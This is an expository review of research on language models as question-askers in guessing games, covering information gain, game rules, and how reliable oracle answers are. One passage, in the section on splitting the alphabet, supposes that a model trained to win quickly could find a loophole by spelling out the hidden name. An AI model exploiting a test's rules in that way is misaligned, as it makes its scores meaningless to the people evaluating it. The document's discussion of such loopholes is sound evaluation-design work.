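# Evaluating language models as question-askers in open-ended guessing games

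## Guessing games as tests of question-asking

In research on language models, a guessing game tests whether one model, the guesser, can name a hidden object by asking questions of another model, the oracle, which knows what the object is. In an open-ended game, the guesser may ask almost any question and starts without a candidate list (an explicit set of possible answers).

*GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest published rules for such a game and illustrates them with an abacus. The guesser first asks about the object's material, and the oracle replies that it is typically wood and beads. The guesser then asks for the object's primary function, and the oracle replies that it is to perform calculations. Next, the guesser asks where people commonly find the object, and the oracle replies that they find it in schools. Finally, the guesser asks whether the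 object is an abacus, and the oracle answers "Correct." None of the first three answers would have been enough alone to identify the object, because a necklace can also be made of wood and beads, and many things in a school help with calculation. The first three questions are open-ended, meaning that they have many possible answers. The last is a direct guess, meaning that it names one object, and it is also a closed question because a yes or a no can answer it.

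In most tests of language models, the tester asks the questions and the model answers them. Hutson and colleagues point out that researchers know much less about models as question-askers, although teaching, medical diagnosis and autonomous decision-making all depend on finding out what one does not yet know. A model that has memorized a medical textbook still has to decide what to ask the patient. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) describe an everyday version of the problem, in which a model given an ambiguous request often picks one plausible reading or tries to cover them all instead of asking what the user meant.

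One experiment suggests that a model's skill at asking questions can't be inferred from its skill at answering them. In *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games*, Zhang, Lu and Jaitly (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as both oracle and guesser in a game with yes, no or maybe answers. Volunteers checked 300 of its answers as oracle and judged about 3% wrong. As guesser, it found the hidden thing within 20 turns in 28% of games. This doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 asked bad questions, since guessing is much harder than answering, and people won only 24% of their games on a smaller set of the same things. Still, its near-perfect answers to single questions were evidently a poor guide to how often it would win as guesser. Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024), in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, claim more directly that language models, especially open-source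 ones, often ask uninformative questions. They measure informativeness by expected information gain.

### Measuring a question in bits

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. If each possible object i has probability pᵢ of being the target, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit, the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. When all N objects are equally likely the formula shrinks to H = log₂ N. Eight equally likely objects therefore hold 3 bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

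Information gain is the entropy before a question minus the entropy after its answer. One can compute it only once the answer is in. Expected information gain is what the question promises beforehand: the gain from each possible answer, weighted by the probability of that answer. In symbols,

EIG = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

With eight equally likely objects and a closed question, everything depends on how many of the eight would get a yes.

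| Objects that would get a yes | Gain if the answer is yes | Gain if the answer is no | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| 2 of 8 | 2.00 bits | 0.42 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1 of 8 | 3.00 bits | 0.19 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 8 of 8 | 0 bits | cannot occur | 0 bits |

The third row is a direct guess. One time in eight it is right and gains all 3 bits. Seven times in eight it is wrong and leaves seven objects, or 2.81 bits of uncertainty, for a gain of 0.19 bits. The expected gain is therefore (1/8 × 3) + (7/8 × 0.19), or 0.54 bits. Information gain and expected information gain need separate names because a lucky guess has a large gain but was still a poor question to ask, given its low expected gain. The question in the bottom row has an expected gain of exactly zero. In *ChatGPT's Information Seeking Strategy*, Bertolazzi, Mazzaccara and colleagues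 (2023) found that this was true of 39% of ChatGPT's second questions about a list of eight objects.

A yes/no question has an expected information gain of at most 1 bit, which it reaches only when both answers are equally likely. The halving strategy is therefore to always ask the question that comes closest to splitting the remaining possibilities in half. Bertolazzi and colleagues give an example with eight candidates, four weapons and four fruits. "Is it a weapon?" gets a no and leaves four. "Is it sweet?" gets a yes and leaves two. The guesser tries the watermelon, which is wrong, and then names the mulberry. Three answers were enough to identify the target, but naming it took a fourth turn. If the watermelon had been correct, the game would have ended in three turns, so the average is 3.5. For a list of N objects that halves evenly, the average is log₂ N + ½ turns.

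Going through the list one object at a time takes about N/2 turns. With eight candidates the two strategies hardly differ. With hundreds they differ enormously. GuessingGame draws its targets from a corpus of 858 everyday objects, and if the guesser knew all 858 and held them equally likely, its uncertainty would be log₂ 858 = 9.74 bits. Nine yes/no answers can form only 512 different sequences, so at least two objects would have to share one, and the guesser could not tell them apart. Ten answers form 1,024 sequences. A strategy that always succeeds thus needs at least 10 closed questions in the worst case, and an 11th turn where the rules demand a correct direct guess at the end. Naming objects one by one would take some 429 turns on average. (These figures follow from the size of the corpus; Hutson and colleagues do not give them.)

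Assuming that all objects are equally likely is cautious, because the entropy is lower when some are more likely than others. In that case, the best question splits the probability in half, which may mean separating two very likely objects from a hundred unlikely ones.

### Why the sum fails without a list

The guesser in GuessingGame does not know the set of 858 objects and is told only to look for a physical object or material. Any guesser that can find all 858 by closed questions alone still needs at least 10 questions for some of them, because this limit follows from the number of possible answer sequences, not from what the guesser knows. The limit does not apply to open-ended questions, since one answer can carry several bits. But when the guesser does not know the set, nobody can guarantee that 10 or 11 turns will be enough or say how informative a given question is.

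The difficulty is that a question's value depends on the set of possible objects. If the set is four weapons and four fruits, "Is it a weapon?" is worth one bit. A guesser without a list must consider everyday objects in general, and if one in a hundred of those is a weapon, the same question is worth 0.08 bits. An open game has no set of possibilities except the one the guesser uses, if it uses one at all, and two guessers may use quite different sets.

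The set of possible targets also has no clear boundaries. Hutson and colleagues report games in which the target was "container" but the guesser kept trying to distinguish between a thermos, a canteen and a water bottle. Without a printed list, the guesser had no reason to expect such a general word. Answers also don't always divide objects into two groups. Chopsticks, for example, may or may not be metal, and in Zhang and colleagues' game, around a fifth of the oracle's answers about things were "Maybe".

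Pedrozo and colleagues tested how much a list of the remaining cities helps the guesser. The targets were the 40 most populous cities in their database, so identifying one required log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits. A separate model crossed off cities after each answer so that each question could be scored by the information it gained. The guesser was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, which saw the remaining cities at each turn in one condition and only the conversation in the other. With the list, it won every game, taking 9.3 turns on average and gaining 0.64 bits per turn. Without it, the model won 81% of games, took 18.7 turns on average, and gained 0.35 bits per turn. Even 0.64 bits is well below the 1 bit gained by a question that splits the remaining cities in half. The gap between the two conditions is hard to interpret because, without the list, the guesser didn't know which 40 cities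 were possible and also had to keep track of which ones had been ruled out.

People without a list also fall short of halving the possibilities with each question. de Vries, Pietquin and colleagues (2016), in *GuessWhat?!*, collected some 155,000 dialogues in which one person located an object in a photograph by asking another person yes/no questions. The number of questions would grow with the logarithm of the number of objects if players halved perfectly, and in proportion to the number of objects if they named them in turn. The actual growth was between the two. The researchers offer three conjectures: players could not see the official list of objects and may have overestimated its length, some may have preferred to go object by object, and some may have asked an extra question to make sure. Only the first concerns the missing list, and the data do not distinguish among the three.

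### From Twenty Questions to GuessingGame

The parlor game Twenty Questions, which dates from the eighteenth century at the latest, had no candidate list. Players could word their questions freely, as long as they could be answered yes or no. In 1966, the psychologists Mosher and Hornsby introduced a version with a list to study how children search for information. The asker sees the candidates and asks yes/no questions about them. Bertolazzi and colleagues kept the list and the yes/no format when they gave the game to ChatGPT.

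GuessWhat?! also kept to closed questions, in the players' own words, and showed the asker the list of candidates only when the asker was ready to choose. In Ask-Guess, a game in *GameEval* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the questions are free-form and the asker sees no list. The game that Zhang and colleagues published the same year has no list either, but it limits the guesser to questions that can be answered yes, no or maybe. GuessingGame (Hutson and colleagues, 2025) again combined free-form questions with no list, so its openness was not new. It mainly added measurement, by sorting the questions by type and trying to score each one, though scoring is harder without a list.

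### The abilities that one game mixes

A guesser can lose for several unrelated reasons, and the result alone is not enough to identify which one applies. Researchers divide the abilities involved in different ways. Zhang and colleagues name state tracking, strategic planning and inductive reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues name asking informative questions, updating the set of possibilities and knowing when to stop. Qiao and colleagues also include specific knowledge and instruction following. Apart from following instructions, a guesser must know about objects, choose questions, remember the answers, infer the target, and decide when to guess.

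A model can ask sensible questions and still lose because of gaps in its knowledge. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, failed to guess "yoga mat" in any of its five attempts. Each time, it asked whether the object was plastic, was correctly told that it was, and then considered only objects that people think of as plastic. It did not connect yoga mats with plastic. In other games, missing knowledge is not the problem. Bertolazzi and colleagues built some of their candidate lists from properties that ChatGPT itself had attributed to the objects, so it should have known everything it needed, but it played no better than on lists built from human descriptions.

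To separate choosing questions from inferring the target, Zhang and colleagues replayed finished games and let a different model take only the last turn. Their score gives 0 for a loss and up to 1 for a quick win. GPT-4 playing alone averaged 0.26 on everyday things. When Vicuna 7B, a much weaker open model, made the final guess from GPT-4's questions and answers, the score fell to 0.10. GPT-4 guessing from Vicuna's questions scored 0.08, barely more than the 0.07 Vicuna scored alone. Doing well therefore required both good questions and a good guesser. The test is rough, since the model that took the last turn had to remember and interpret a conversation it had not conducted, but it does show that question-asking and guessing can be separate abilities.

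Memory here means working out what the answers so far have ruled out, since every guesser already has the conversation available. With eight candidates, ChatGPT needed 7.24 questions on average, more than it would take to name the objects one after another. When Bertolazzi and colleagues told it to write out the remaining candidates before each question, the average dropped to 6.4. That is still far from 3.5, so failure to track the candidates explains only part of the problem.

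Some of the remainder came from ChatGPT continuing to ask questions after the answers had narrowed the list to a single object, which it did in 57% of its games. Psychologists have observed the same habit in preschool children. It is normal for adults to ask one extra question to confirm, and how useful caution is depends on the rules. A wrong choice ends GuessWhat?! immediately, but in GuessingGame it uses only one of 50 turns, so a guesser that waits to be certain may use more turns on confirming than it would have lost by guessing wrong.

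## How a game is set up and played

Besides the guesser and the oracle, GuessingGame uses a third language model, the checker, which labels each question by type and sends back any that break the rules. Hutson and colleagues ran the three as separate instances so that nothing the oracle knew could leak to the guesser. Unless they note otherwise, all three are instances of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

### One turn

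Each turn, the guesser sees every earlier question and answer and writes one new question. The checker either accepts it or has the guesser write another. The oracle then answers the accepted question. If it is a correct direct guess, the oracle answers "Correct" and the guesser wins. Otherwise, a new turn begins, and the guesser loses if it hasn't named the object within 50 turns.

Hutson and colleagues write the hidden object as o\*, the question at turn t as Qₜ and the answer as Aₜ. Hₜ₋₁ is the history, meaning all the question-answer pairs before turn t (this H has nothing to do with entropy). A turn is then

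Qₜ = Guesser(Hₜ₋₁)

Aₜ = Oracle(Qₜ, o\*)

The history appears only in the first line, so the oracle has no access to its earlier answers and can't interpret a question like "What else is it used for?" The history contains only questions that the oracle answered, so under this definition a question that the checker sends back doesn't use up a turn.

All three models run at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each word is. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most likely word, and at higher values it picks other words more often. At 0.6, the same guesser can open two games about the same object with different questions, and the oracle can give different answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues, whose game uses yes, no or maybe answers, set the guesser to 0.8 for varied games and the oracle to 0.2 for more consistent answers.

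### Instructions to the three models

Hutson and colleagues tell the guesser to look for a "physical object or physical material". They explain the difference between open-ended and closed questions, give an example of each, and allow both. The guesser may guess directly when it believes it has enough information, and should keep asking if the guess is wrong. It must write only its question, without reasoning, and must not ask "What is the object?"

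These instructions don't mention the 50-turn limit or ask the guesser to be quick. Other designers usually do one or the other. Zhang and colleagues ask for as few queries as possible, and Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, tell the guesser in advance that it has 20 turns. The instructions in GuessingGame allow a guesser to spend ten turns confirming what it already suspects, so a game may run long because the guesser wasn't told to hurry as well as because it lacks skill.

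The oracle's instructions name the object. The oracle must answer a correct guess with only "Correct", and it may not guess or ask questions itself. Hutson and colleagues set no limit on the length of its answers and never tell it to keep the name secret. In Ask-Guess, by contrast, Qiao and colleagues forbid the oracle to say the word and count the game as a failure if it does. This happened in 23% of ChatGPT's games when the oracle began by describing the object.

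The checker gets definitions and examples of five types of question: attribute, function, location, category and direct guess. It must reply with the name of exactly one type. This can enforce a restriction such as "function questions only", but no reply marks a question as forbidden outright.

### The 858 objects

The targets come from a list that Jiang and Riloff (2021) compiled for *Learning Prototypical Functions for Physical Artifacts*. They were studying what objects are for, so they wanted human-made things with a typical use, such as knives, which are for cutting. They started with WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and took every term under "artifact" except buildings and roads. They then dropped words whose first listed meaning was something else. The remaining 8,822 terms still included abstractions such as "modernism", so they kept only nouns that crowd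 workers had rated at least 4.5 out of 5 for concreteness, which left 1,017. Three annotators chose a typical function for each one, and Jiang and Riloff discarded 72 on which all three disagreed and 7 that were not artifacts. Of the final 938 objects, 145 were things to wear and 76 were things that hold other things.

Hutson and colleagues cut this list by another 80. They removed categories that don't denote a specific object, such as "apparel" and "appliance", and duplicates, such as "ax" beside "axe".

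Jiang and Riloff left natural objects and food out of their list, but nobody tells the guesser this, so it may use questions to rule out animals and fruit. The list also suits questions about function. For about nine in ten of the 938 objects, at least two of the three annotators had agreed on a typical use, so asking what the object is for should usually get a clear answer. The same question would be much less helpful in a game about rocks and snakes, which are Jiang and Riloff's examples of things without a typical function. Pedrozo and colleagues instead used very large cities as targets, so that even a small oracle model could answer questions about them.

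Removing categories can't completely solve the problem of general targets, because most words for objects also cover several kinds of object. "Container", for example, stayed on the list. A thermos is a container, but "Is it a thermos?" is still a wrong guess, since the guesser has to name the oracle's own word. General targets are also hard to describe. A container can be metal, glass or cardboard, and an oracle that picks one of these may steer the guesser toward a particular kind of container. Hutson and colleagues also tell the oracle to accept a guess of the form "Is it a type of container?", which the checker would probably label as a category question. A guesser could therefore win by accident while still narrowing down the possibilities.

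Hutson and colleagues play each of their 858 objects once per condition. The abstract's "across 858 games with multiple models and prompting strategies" therefore gives the number of games in each condition, not the total. Their main comparison of models has seven conditions, or 6,006 games, not counting the other experiments. Since every condition uses the same objects, none has easier targets. But one game per object is too few to distinguish a hard object from an unlucky game. Qiao and colleagues play each of their 100 words 100 times, and Zhang and colleagues play each target five times.

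### Questions that give the game away

An open-ended guessing game needs a rule that lets players ask about the object but not ask what it is. Without one, a player can ask "What is the object?" and win in two turns, by hearing the name and then repeating it. Games limited to yes-or-no questions don't need this rule, because that question can't be answered with a yes or a no. Hutson and colleagues forbid "What is the object?" and any "similarly trivializing question". They don't define the second phrase or report how often the checker sent a question back.

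Some questions are easy to rule out. "What is it called?" rewords the forbidden question. "What is another word for it?" asks for a synonym, and a guesser that hears "couch" will soon try "sofa". Asking for the name in French works just as well. Questions about spelling can give the name away one letter at a time ("What letter does it begin with?") or all at once ("How do you spell it?"). One could exclude all of these by banning any question whose answer would change if the same object had a different name, since such a question is about the word rather than the object.

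That test doesn't exclude questions that are about the object but ask for too much, such as "Describe it fully". A guesser could also combine the first three turns of the abacus game into one by asking, "What is it made of, what is it for and where do people keep it?" The published instructions don't clearly rule this out.

Even an ordinary question about an object's function can practically end the game. If the object is a corkscrew, the truthful answer is that it pulls corks out of bottles, which leaves little to guess. If it is an abacus, the answer that it is for calculating still leaves calculators and slide rules. How much the answer reveals depends on the object and on how precise the oracle is. It would be strange to ban questions about function, since a sensible guesser should ask them. A designer who wanted to prevent such quick wins would have to restrict the answers, perhaps to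 a few words or a single property.

It is also unclear how the ban on asking "What is the object?" works in the forced-open condition, where the guesser may ask only open-ended questions apart from direct guesses. Hutson and colleagues publish separate instructions for this condition, but neither these nor the checker's instructions include the sentence forbidding the question. The researchers describe the ban as part of every game, so their program may enforce it in some other way. Still, the guesser needs the sentence most in this condition, because "What is the object?" is the kind of open-ended question it has been told to ask.

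Other games have different rules about asking for the answer. Zhang and colleagues instruct the oracle to answer "No" to any question that asks for it, so the guesser loses a turn instead of getting a chance to rephrase. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) uses an open-ended game called Guess My City, in which the guesser may not ask directly for the name of the city or country. But one of the example questions in the instructions is about the kind of landmarks the city is known for, and an answer that mentions the Eiffel Tower would reveal both.

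### Splitting the alphabet

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) came across questions about spelling by chance in *Game of Thought*. In their version of Twenty Questions, the guesser has a list of candidates and asks closed questions. They used a prompt from earlier work to instruct the model to split the list as evenly as possible, with the numbers of yes and no items differing by at most one. Some of the resulting questions, mainly from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, were about names, such as whether the item's name began with a letter from A to M, whether it was longer than seven characters, or whether the name of a dog or cat breed was a single word.

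Questions about the first letter of an item's name score very well on expected information gain. A list of names is easy to divide alphabetically, the answers are rarely ambiguous, and seven even splits are enough to identify one of 128 items. Cui and colleagues object to these questions because a respondent in a realistic setting may find them difficult to answer. For example, a patient who doesn't know what disease they have can't say whether its name begins with a letter from A to M. Which questions a designer should allow therefore depends on what the game is meant to represent, not on information gain alone.

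Cui and colleagues wrote a second prompt that told the model to avoid unnatural questions, such as ones about the number of words in an item's name. With this prompt, when GPT-4.1 wrote its own questions without a search procedure, the worst-case game length rose from 12.9 questions to 16.2 on a set of 128 items and from 11.7 to 13.8 on 136 common items. It stayed at 7.8 on 25 breeds. The second prompt also dropped the instruction to split the items evenly, so the loss of unnatural questions may explain only part of the increase. Cui and colleagues did not see unnatural questions when the model played a doctor or a car mechanic, possibly because the role itself discouraged them.

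A guesser could also spell out the answer without a list. Five closed questions can distinguish 32 possibilities, which is enough to identify any of the 26 letters. A nine-letter name would therefore take at most 45 questions, leaving five turns for guessing under GuessingGame's limit of 50. With open-ended questions, the guesser would need only one turn per letter, or one for the whole word. Hutson and colleagues do not report a guesser that tried this. Their guessers had little incentive to, since they were not asked to be quick. A model trained to win in as few turns as possible would have more incentive to find this strategy.

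### Rules that differ between games

The table compares GuessingGame with two earlier games that also give the guesser no list.

| | GuessingGame (Hutson and colleagues) | Ask-Guess (Qiao and colleagues) | Entity-deduction game (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 858 human-made objects | 100 labels from an image collection | Things of many kinds, and celebrities |
| Turn limit | 50 | 30 | 20 |
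| Questions | Open-ended or closed | Free-form | Closed, with "maybe" possible |
| Answers | Any length | Short, with hints allowed | Yes, No or Maybe ("Dunno" for celebrities) |
| Safeguard against giving away the name | Guesser must rewrite a question that asks for it | Game fails if the oracle says it | Oracle answers "No" to a question that asks for it |
| Instruction to use few turns | No | Yes | Yes |
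| Who decides that a guess is correct | The oracle | The oracle | A program that matches text |
| Games per target in each condition | 1 | 100 | 5 |

With so many differences, a success rate from one of these games can't be compared directly with a success rate from another.

The turn limit alone makes a large difference. Twenty yes/no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ objects, or just over a million, so even the shortest limit here would be more than enough for a guesser that always halved the possibilities. Real guessers don't always do this, so 50 turns give them much more time to recover from bad questions or to try one object after another. Zhang and colleagues tell the guesser just before its last turn that it must guess, but in GuessingGame the guesser can use its 50th turn to ask another question and lose without having guessed.

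The length of the answers matters even when the question is closed. In one of Qiao and colleagues' examples, the object is an apple and the guesser asks whether it is a living thing. The oracle says no but adds that it comes from a living thing, which is much more informative than a plain no. The oracle in GuessingGame is equally free to add such details. Qiao and colleagues also tried letting the oracle describe the object before the first question. GPT-4 then needed an average of 1.6 rounds in the games it won, compared with 4.0 without the description.

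Designers disagree most about how to treat wrong guesses. In GuessingGame and Guess My City, a wrong guess uses up a turn, so the guesser has to choose between guessing and asking another question. Tsaknakis and colleagues remove this choice. After every turn, their guesser names its best guess outside the conversation and a separate model checks it, so a guesser with twenty turns also gets twenty guesses that don't use up turns. Cui and colleagues, by contrast, end the game only when the answers have eliminated every item but one. They compare this to an infinite penalty for a wrong guess, and argue that it suits medicine, where a doctor wants to rule out the alternatives before starting treatment.

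Tsaknakis and colleagues also tested the effect of telling the guesser the topic, using 20 objects from each of five topics. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, identified 93% of the fruits when told the topic and 20% when not. With animals, withholding the topic made almost no difference (93% and 97%). Tsaknakis and colleagues explain that most models begin with a question such as whether the object is a living thing, which quickly narrows the search when the target is an animal. GuessingGame falls between announcing the topic and withholding it, since "physical object or physical material" rules out sports and weather but leaves many possibilities.

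Finally, the designer has to decide what counts as naming the object. Zhang and colleagues use a program that looks for the exact name in the guesser's message. They prefer this to a more lenient check because it doesn't depend on another model's judgment. But the program gives no credit for "couch" if the target is "sofa", and it counts the question "Is it part of a printer?" as a win if the target is "printer".

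Hutson et al. and Qiao et al. let the oracle decide whether a guess is correct. Both accept "a type of" followed by the right word, but neither gives a general rule for synonyms. Two more recent yes/no games have more detailed instructions. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026), the oracle gets a list of phrasings that count as a correct guess, including "I think it's" followed by the name. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), each reply to the guesser contains an answer (yes, no or maybe) and a status ("continue" or "solved"). If the target is a penguin and the guesser asks whether it is a bird, the answer is yes but the status is "continue", which signals that a more specific guess is needed.

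## The oracle that answers the questions

A guesser's score depends partly on the model that answers its questions, even when a table of results lists only the guesser. A wrong answer can lead a good guesser toward the wrong kind of object, and a generous answer can make up for a poor question.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the oracle can matter. Its test suite, MT-InfoSeek, includes a version of Twenty Questions without a candidate list. The oracle may reply only "Yes", "No", "Partially" or "Not applicable" until the guesser names the target. Six guessers played the game with two oracles, GPT-5-mini (a small OpenAI model) and Qwen3-30B (an open model from Alibaba). The targets came from two sets, one of 111 common animals, places, foods and objects, and one of 200 general objects.

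| Guesser | Common targets, GPT-5-mini answering | Common targets, Qwen3-30B answering | Objects, GPT-5-mini answering | Objects, Qwen3-30B answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.1% | 39.6% | 42.0% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.7% | 45.9% | 33.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 42.3% | 39.6% | 38.0% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning version) | 27.9% | 27.0% | 26.5% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning version) | 22.5% | 20.7% | 13.5% | 21.0% |
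| gpt-oss-20B | 17.1% | 20.7% | 11.0% | 14.5% |

On the common targets, GPT-5 beat Google's Gemini 3 Flash when GPT-5-mini answered and lost to it when Qwen3-30B answered. Some of this may be luck, since GPT-5's two scores differ by 16 games out of 111, and one gap of that size could easily arise by chance among twelve such comparisons. But GPT-5 also did worse with Qwen3-30B on the objects, so the oracle probably had some effect. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B did better with the Qwen oracle on both sets, and the larger Qwen guesser did about equally well with either oracle, so the results show no general advantage to having an oracle from the same company.

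### The oracle in GuessingGame

In GuessingGame, the default oracle is the same Llama model as the guesser. Hutson and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as guessers and do not mention changing the oracle for those games. Llama probably answered the questions throughout, in which case only the Llama guesser played against a copy of itself.

Using the same oracle for every guesser is good design, because differences between guessers then can't come from differences between oracles. Pedrozo and colleagues also use one oracle in their city game, where Qwen3-8B answers every guesser, including another instance of Qwen3-8B. They don't expect it to favor that instance, since the questions are factual. But the pairing could still help the guesser, because two copies of a model share the same errors. If Llama has wrongly learned that some object is usually plastic, a Llama oracle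 will answer accordingly, and a Llama guesser with the same error may still find the object. The same answer would mislead a guesser without that error. Two copies of a model may also agree on what counts as "large" or "a tool".

Nobody has measured this effect in GuessingGame. It wasn't strong enough to put Llama ahead, since GPT-4o and Gemini both had higher success rates in the standard condition, where the guesser may ask open-ended or closed questions. Measuring it would require every guesser to play with every oracle, as Huang and colleagues did with two.

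The oracle in GuessingGame also decides when a guess is "Correct". If it accepts a wrong name, the guesser gets a win it didn't earn. If it rejects the right name, the guesser will probably rule out the answer and spend its remaining turns on other objects. Wrong rejections can't have been common in every kind of game, because the Llama guesser won 97.4% of its games in the forced-open condition. But some of those wins could have been wrong acceptances, which would raise the success rate. A simple program could check for these by comparing each winning guess with the target's name and sending any that differ to a person for review. Hutson and colleagues don't report such a check.

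### Wrong answers and misleading ones

Hutson and colleagues describe several ways games went wrong. In some, the oracle gave an incorrect answer, usually because it misunderstood the question or misjudged how it applied to the object. Some of these errors had little effect, while others derailed the game. The researchers see no simple remedy because the errors come from gaps and inconsistencies in the oracle's knowledge of objects.

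In other games the answer was true but misleading. Suppose a person can only just hold the object in their hands. The guesser asks, "Can it be held in your hands?", the oracle says yes, and the guesser then looks for something much smaller. A person would probably answer "just about". The oracle in GuessingGame can say that too, but an oracle limited to one-word replies can't.

The third problem is that guesses can be more specific or more general than the target. In the games where the target was "container", the oracle was right to reject "thermos", but each such rejection suggested that the object was some other specific kind of container. Guesses can also be too general, as when the guesser asks whether the target is an object or is man-made, which rules out almost nothing. Hutson and colleagues blame the guesser for both, but the rules are partly responsible for the first, because the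 oracle has no instruction to say that a guess is too specific. A reply such as "more general than that" would let the guesser recover at once.

Hutson and colleagues give these examples without saying how often each problem occurred. The only accuracy figure they report is for the checker, which labeled 95% of 1,000 questions correctly. Without error rates for the oracle, readers can't tell how many games were lost because of its mistakes.

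### An audit of yes/no oracles

The most thorough check of oracles in a game of this kind comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested theirs in four ways.

To test consistency, they put each logged question to the same oracle three times at a temperature of 0.6, the setting also used in GuessingGame. On the two sets of targets, all three answers agreed for 95.4% and 95.6% of questions with Qwen3-30B, and for 92.7% and 91.9% with GPT-5-mini. Most of the variation involved one of the uncertain replies rather than a switch between yes and no.

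They then compared different models on the same 545 questions. Qwen3-30B agreed with GPT-5-mini on 93.4% of them and with GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model, on 94.1%. Again, most disagreements were about whether a question had a definite answer. For example, Qwen3-30B answered no when asked whether a Christmas tree is a living thing and yes when asked whether Mount Rushmore is man-made, while the other two models gave uncertain replies to both questions. An annotator agreed with the uncertain replies in both cases.

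Agreement between models doesn't show that their answer is right. Asked whether a T. rex is a living thing, GPT-5.4 and the annotator said yes, but Qwen3-30B and GPT-5-mini both said no, possibly because they took "living" to mean "alive today". That would be a reasonable reading, but a guesser given that answer would rule out animals.

For the third test, the annotator labeled 300 questions, 150 for each set of targets, without seeing the oracles' answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the annotator most often, with a share of 0.960 on both sets. GPT-5-mini scored 0.953 and 0.940, and the lowest score was Qwen3-30B's 0.907 on the common targets. Because there was only one annotator, the test can't show how often two people would have disagreed on the same questions.

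In the last test, Huang and colleagues checked whether oracle errors could explain the lost games. They had two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, label the questions from 111 games, and kept the 1,669 turns on which both gave the same definite yes or no. The oracle, GPT-5-mini, gave a different answer on just 0.1% of these turns. The researchers found no oracle error in 110 of the 111 games, yet the guesser lost 72% of those 110, or about 80 games. Clear mistakes by the oracle therefore explain almost none of the losses.

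This test leaves out the borderline questions, which are where the other three tests found most of the disagreement. One can estimate how many it left out. The only guesser in the table that lost 72% of its games on the 111 common targets with GPT-5-mini answering is the larger Qwen model, and its games lasted 18.0 turns on average, or about 2,000 turns in all. If those are the games that Huang and colleagues audited, the test skipped roughly one turn in six. (This estimate is not in their paper.)

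Those turns could matter a great deal, because a guesser that gets a "no" about the Christmas tree may rule out plants as firmly as if the "no" were clear-cut. Borderline questions also tend to become more common late in a game, when the guesser is trying to separate similar things. The audit shows that a good oracle rarely gets an easy question wrong, but it doesn't show that unclear answers are harmless.

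The audit also doesn't supply the missing error rate for GuessingGame, because GuessingGame's oracle, Llama 3.3 70B, is older than any of the audited models and answers in free text, which can be wrong in more ways than a single word.

### How errors add up

Even a low error rate can affect many games, because each game has many answers. If the oracle gets a share e of its answers wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that a game with n answers contains at least one error is

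P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

At an error rate of 5%, a game with 20 answers has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, since 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. A game with eight answers has a 34% chance. The table gives the same calculation for other error rates and for a game that uses all 50 turns allowed in GuessingGame.

| Errors per answer | 8 answers | 20 answers | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
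| 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 34% | 64% | 92% |

An oracle like GPT-5-mini belongs in the top row if we use Huang and colleagues' figure for clear-cut questions, but in the bottom row if we count every disagreement with their annotator as an error.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. An oracle that is mistaken about what an object is made of will probably give wrong answers to several questions about its material, weight and strength. Errors then affect fewer games than the table shows, but those games contain more of them. A 5% error rate still averages one error per 20 answers.

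A guesser can still win after the oracle gives a wrong answer if it treats answers as strong hints, especially with 50 turns. If it instead rules out everything inconsistent with each answer, a single error eliminates the target, and the guesser can't recover it without reconsidering earlier answers. Finding an error in a lost game also doesn't show that the error caused the loss. At an error rate of 5% per answer, 92% of all 50-turn games would contain at least one error, including those that a poor guesser would have lost anyway.

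The oracle has fewer chances to make errors in a short game, which gives an extra advantage to a guesser that finishes quickly. The advantage is smaller if the guesser's questions call for long answers, because each additional statement could be wrong.

### Helpful, random and adversarial oracles

Sometimes several answers are equally valid, and how the oracle chooses among them affects how hard the game is. Huang and colleagues tested three ways of choosing in the parts of MT-InfoSeek where a program answers the questions.

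In one of these tasks, the guesser receives rules about a person called Alice, such as that anyone who is plain and proud is smart, along with some facts about her. It must work out whether she has a certain trait by asking about her other traits. Many combinations of these other traits can be consistent with the rules and with the hidden answer, so the program has some freedom in what to reply:

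- A helpful oracle (the researchers call it cooperative) gives the reply that does most to settle the hidden answer.
- A random oracle picks any consistent reply, and may say "not sure" when the facts leave the trait open.
- An adversarial oracle gives the reply that leaves the most possibilities open, without ever contradicting the rules or what it has already said.

Models did better on these logic problems with the helpful oracle than with the random or adversarial one. The adversarial oracle wasn't always slower than the random one, since it could not say "not sure". Huang and colleagues used the adversarial oracle for their main results so that a model couldn't succeed because of overly generous replies.

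They also reran a task about gene networks with the random and helpful oracles, using four models. All four obtained enough information to determine the answer most often with the helpful oracle. The share of games in which they did so still fell as the number of missing facts rose from one to four, by 30 to 42 percentage points with the random oracle and by 25 to 39 with the helpful one. The researchers did not try the three oracles in Twenty Questions.

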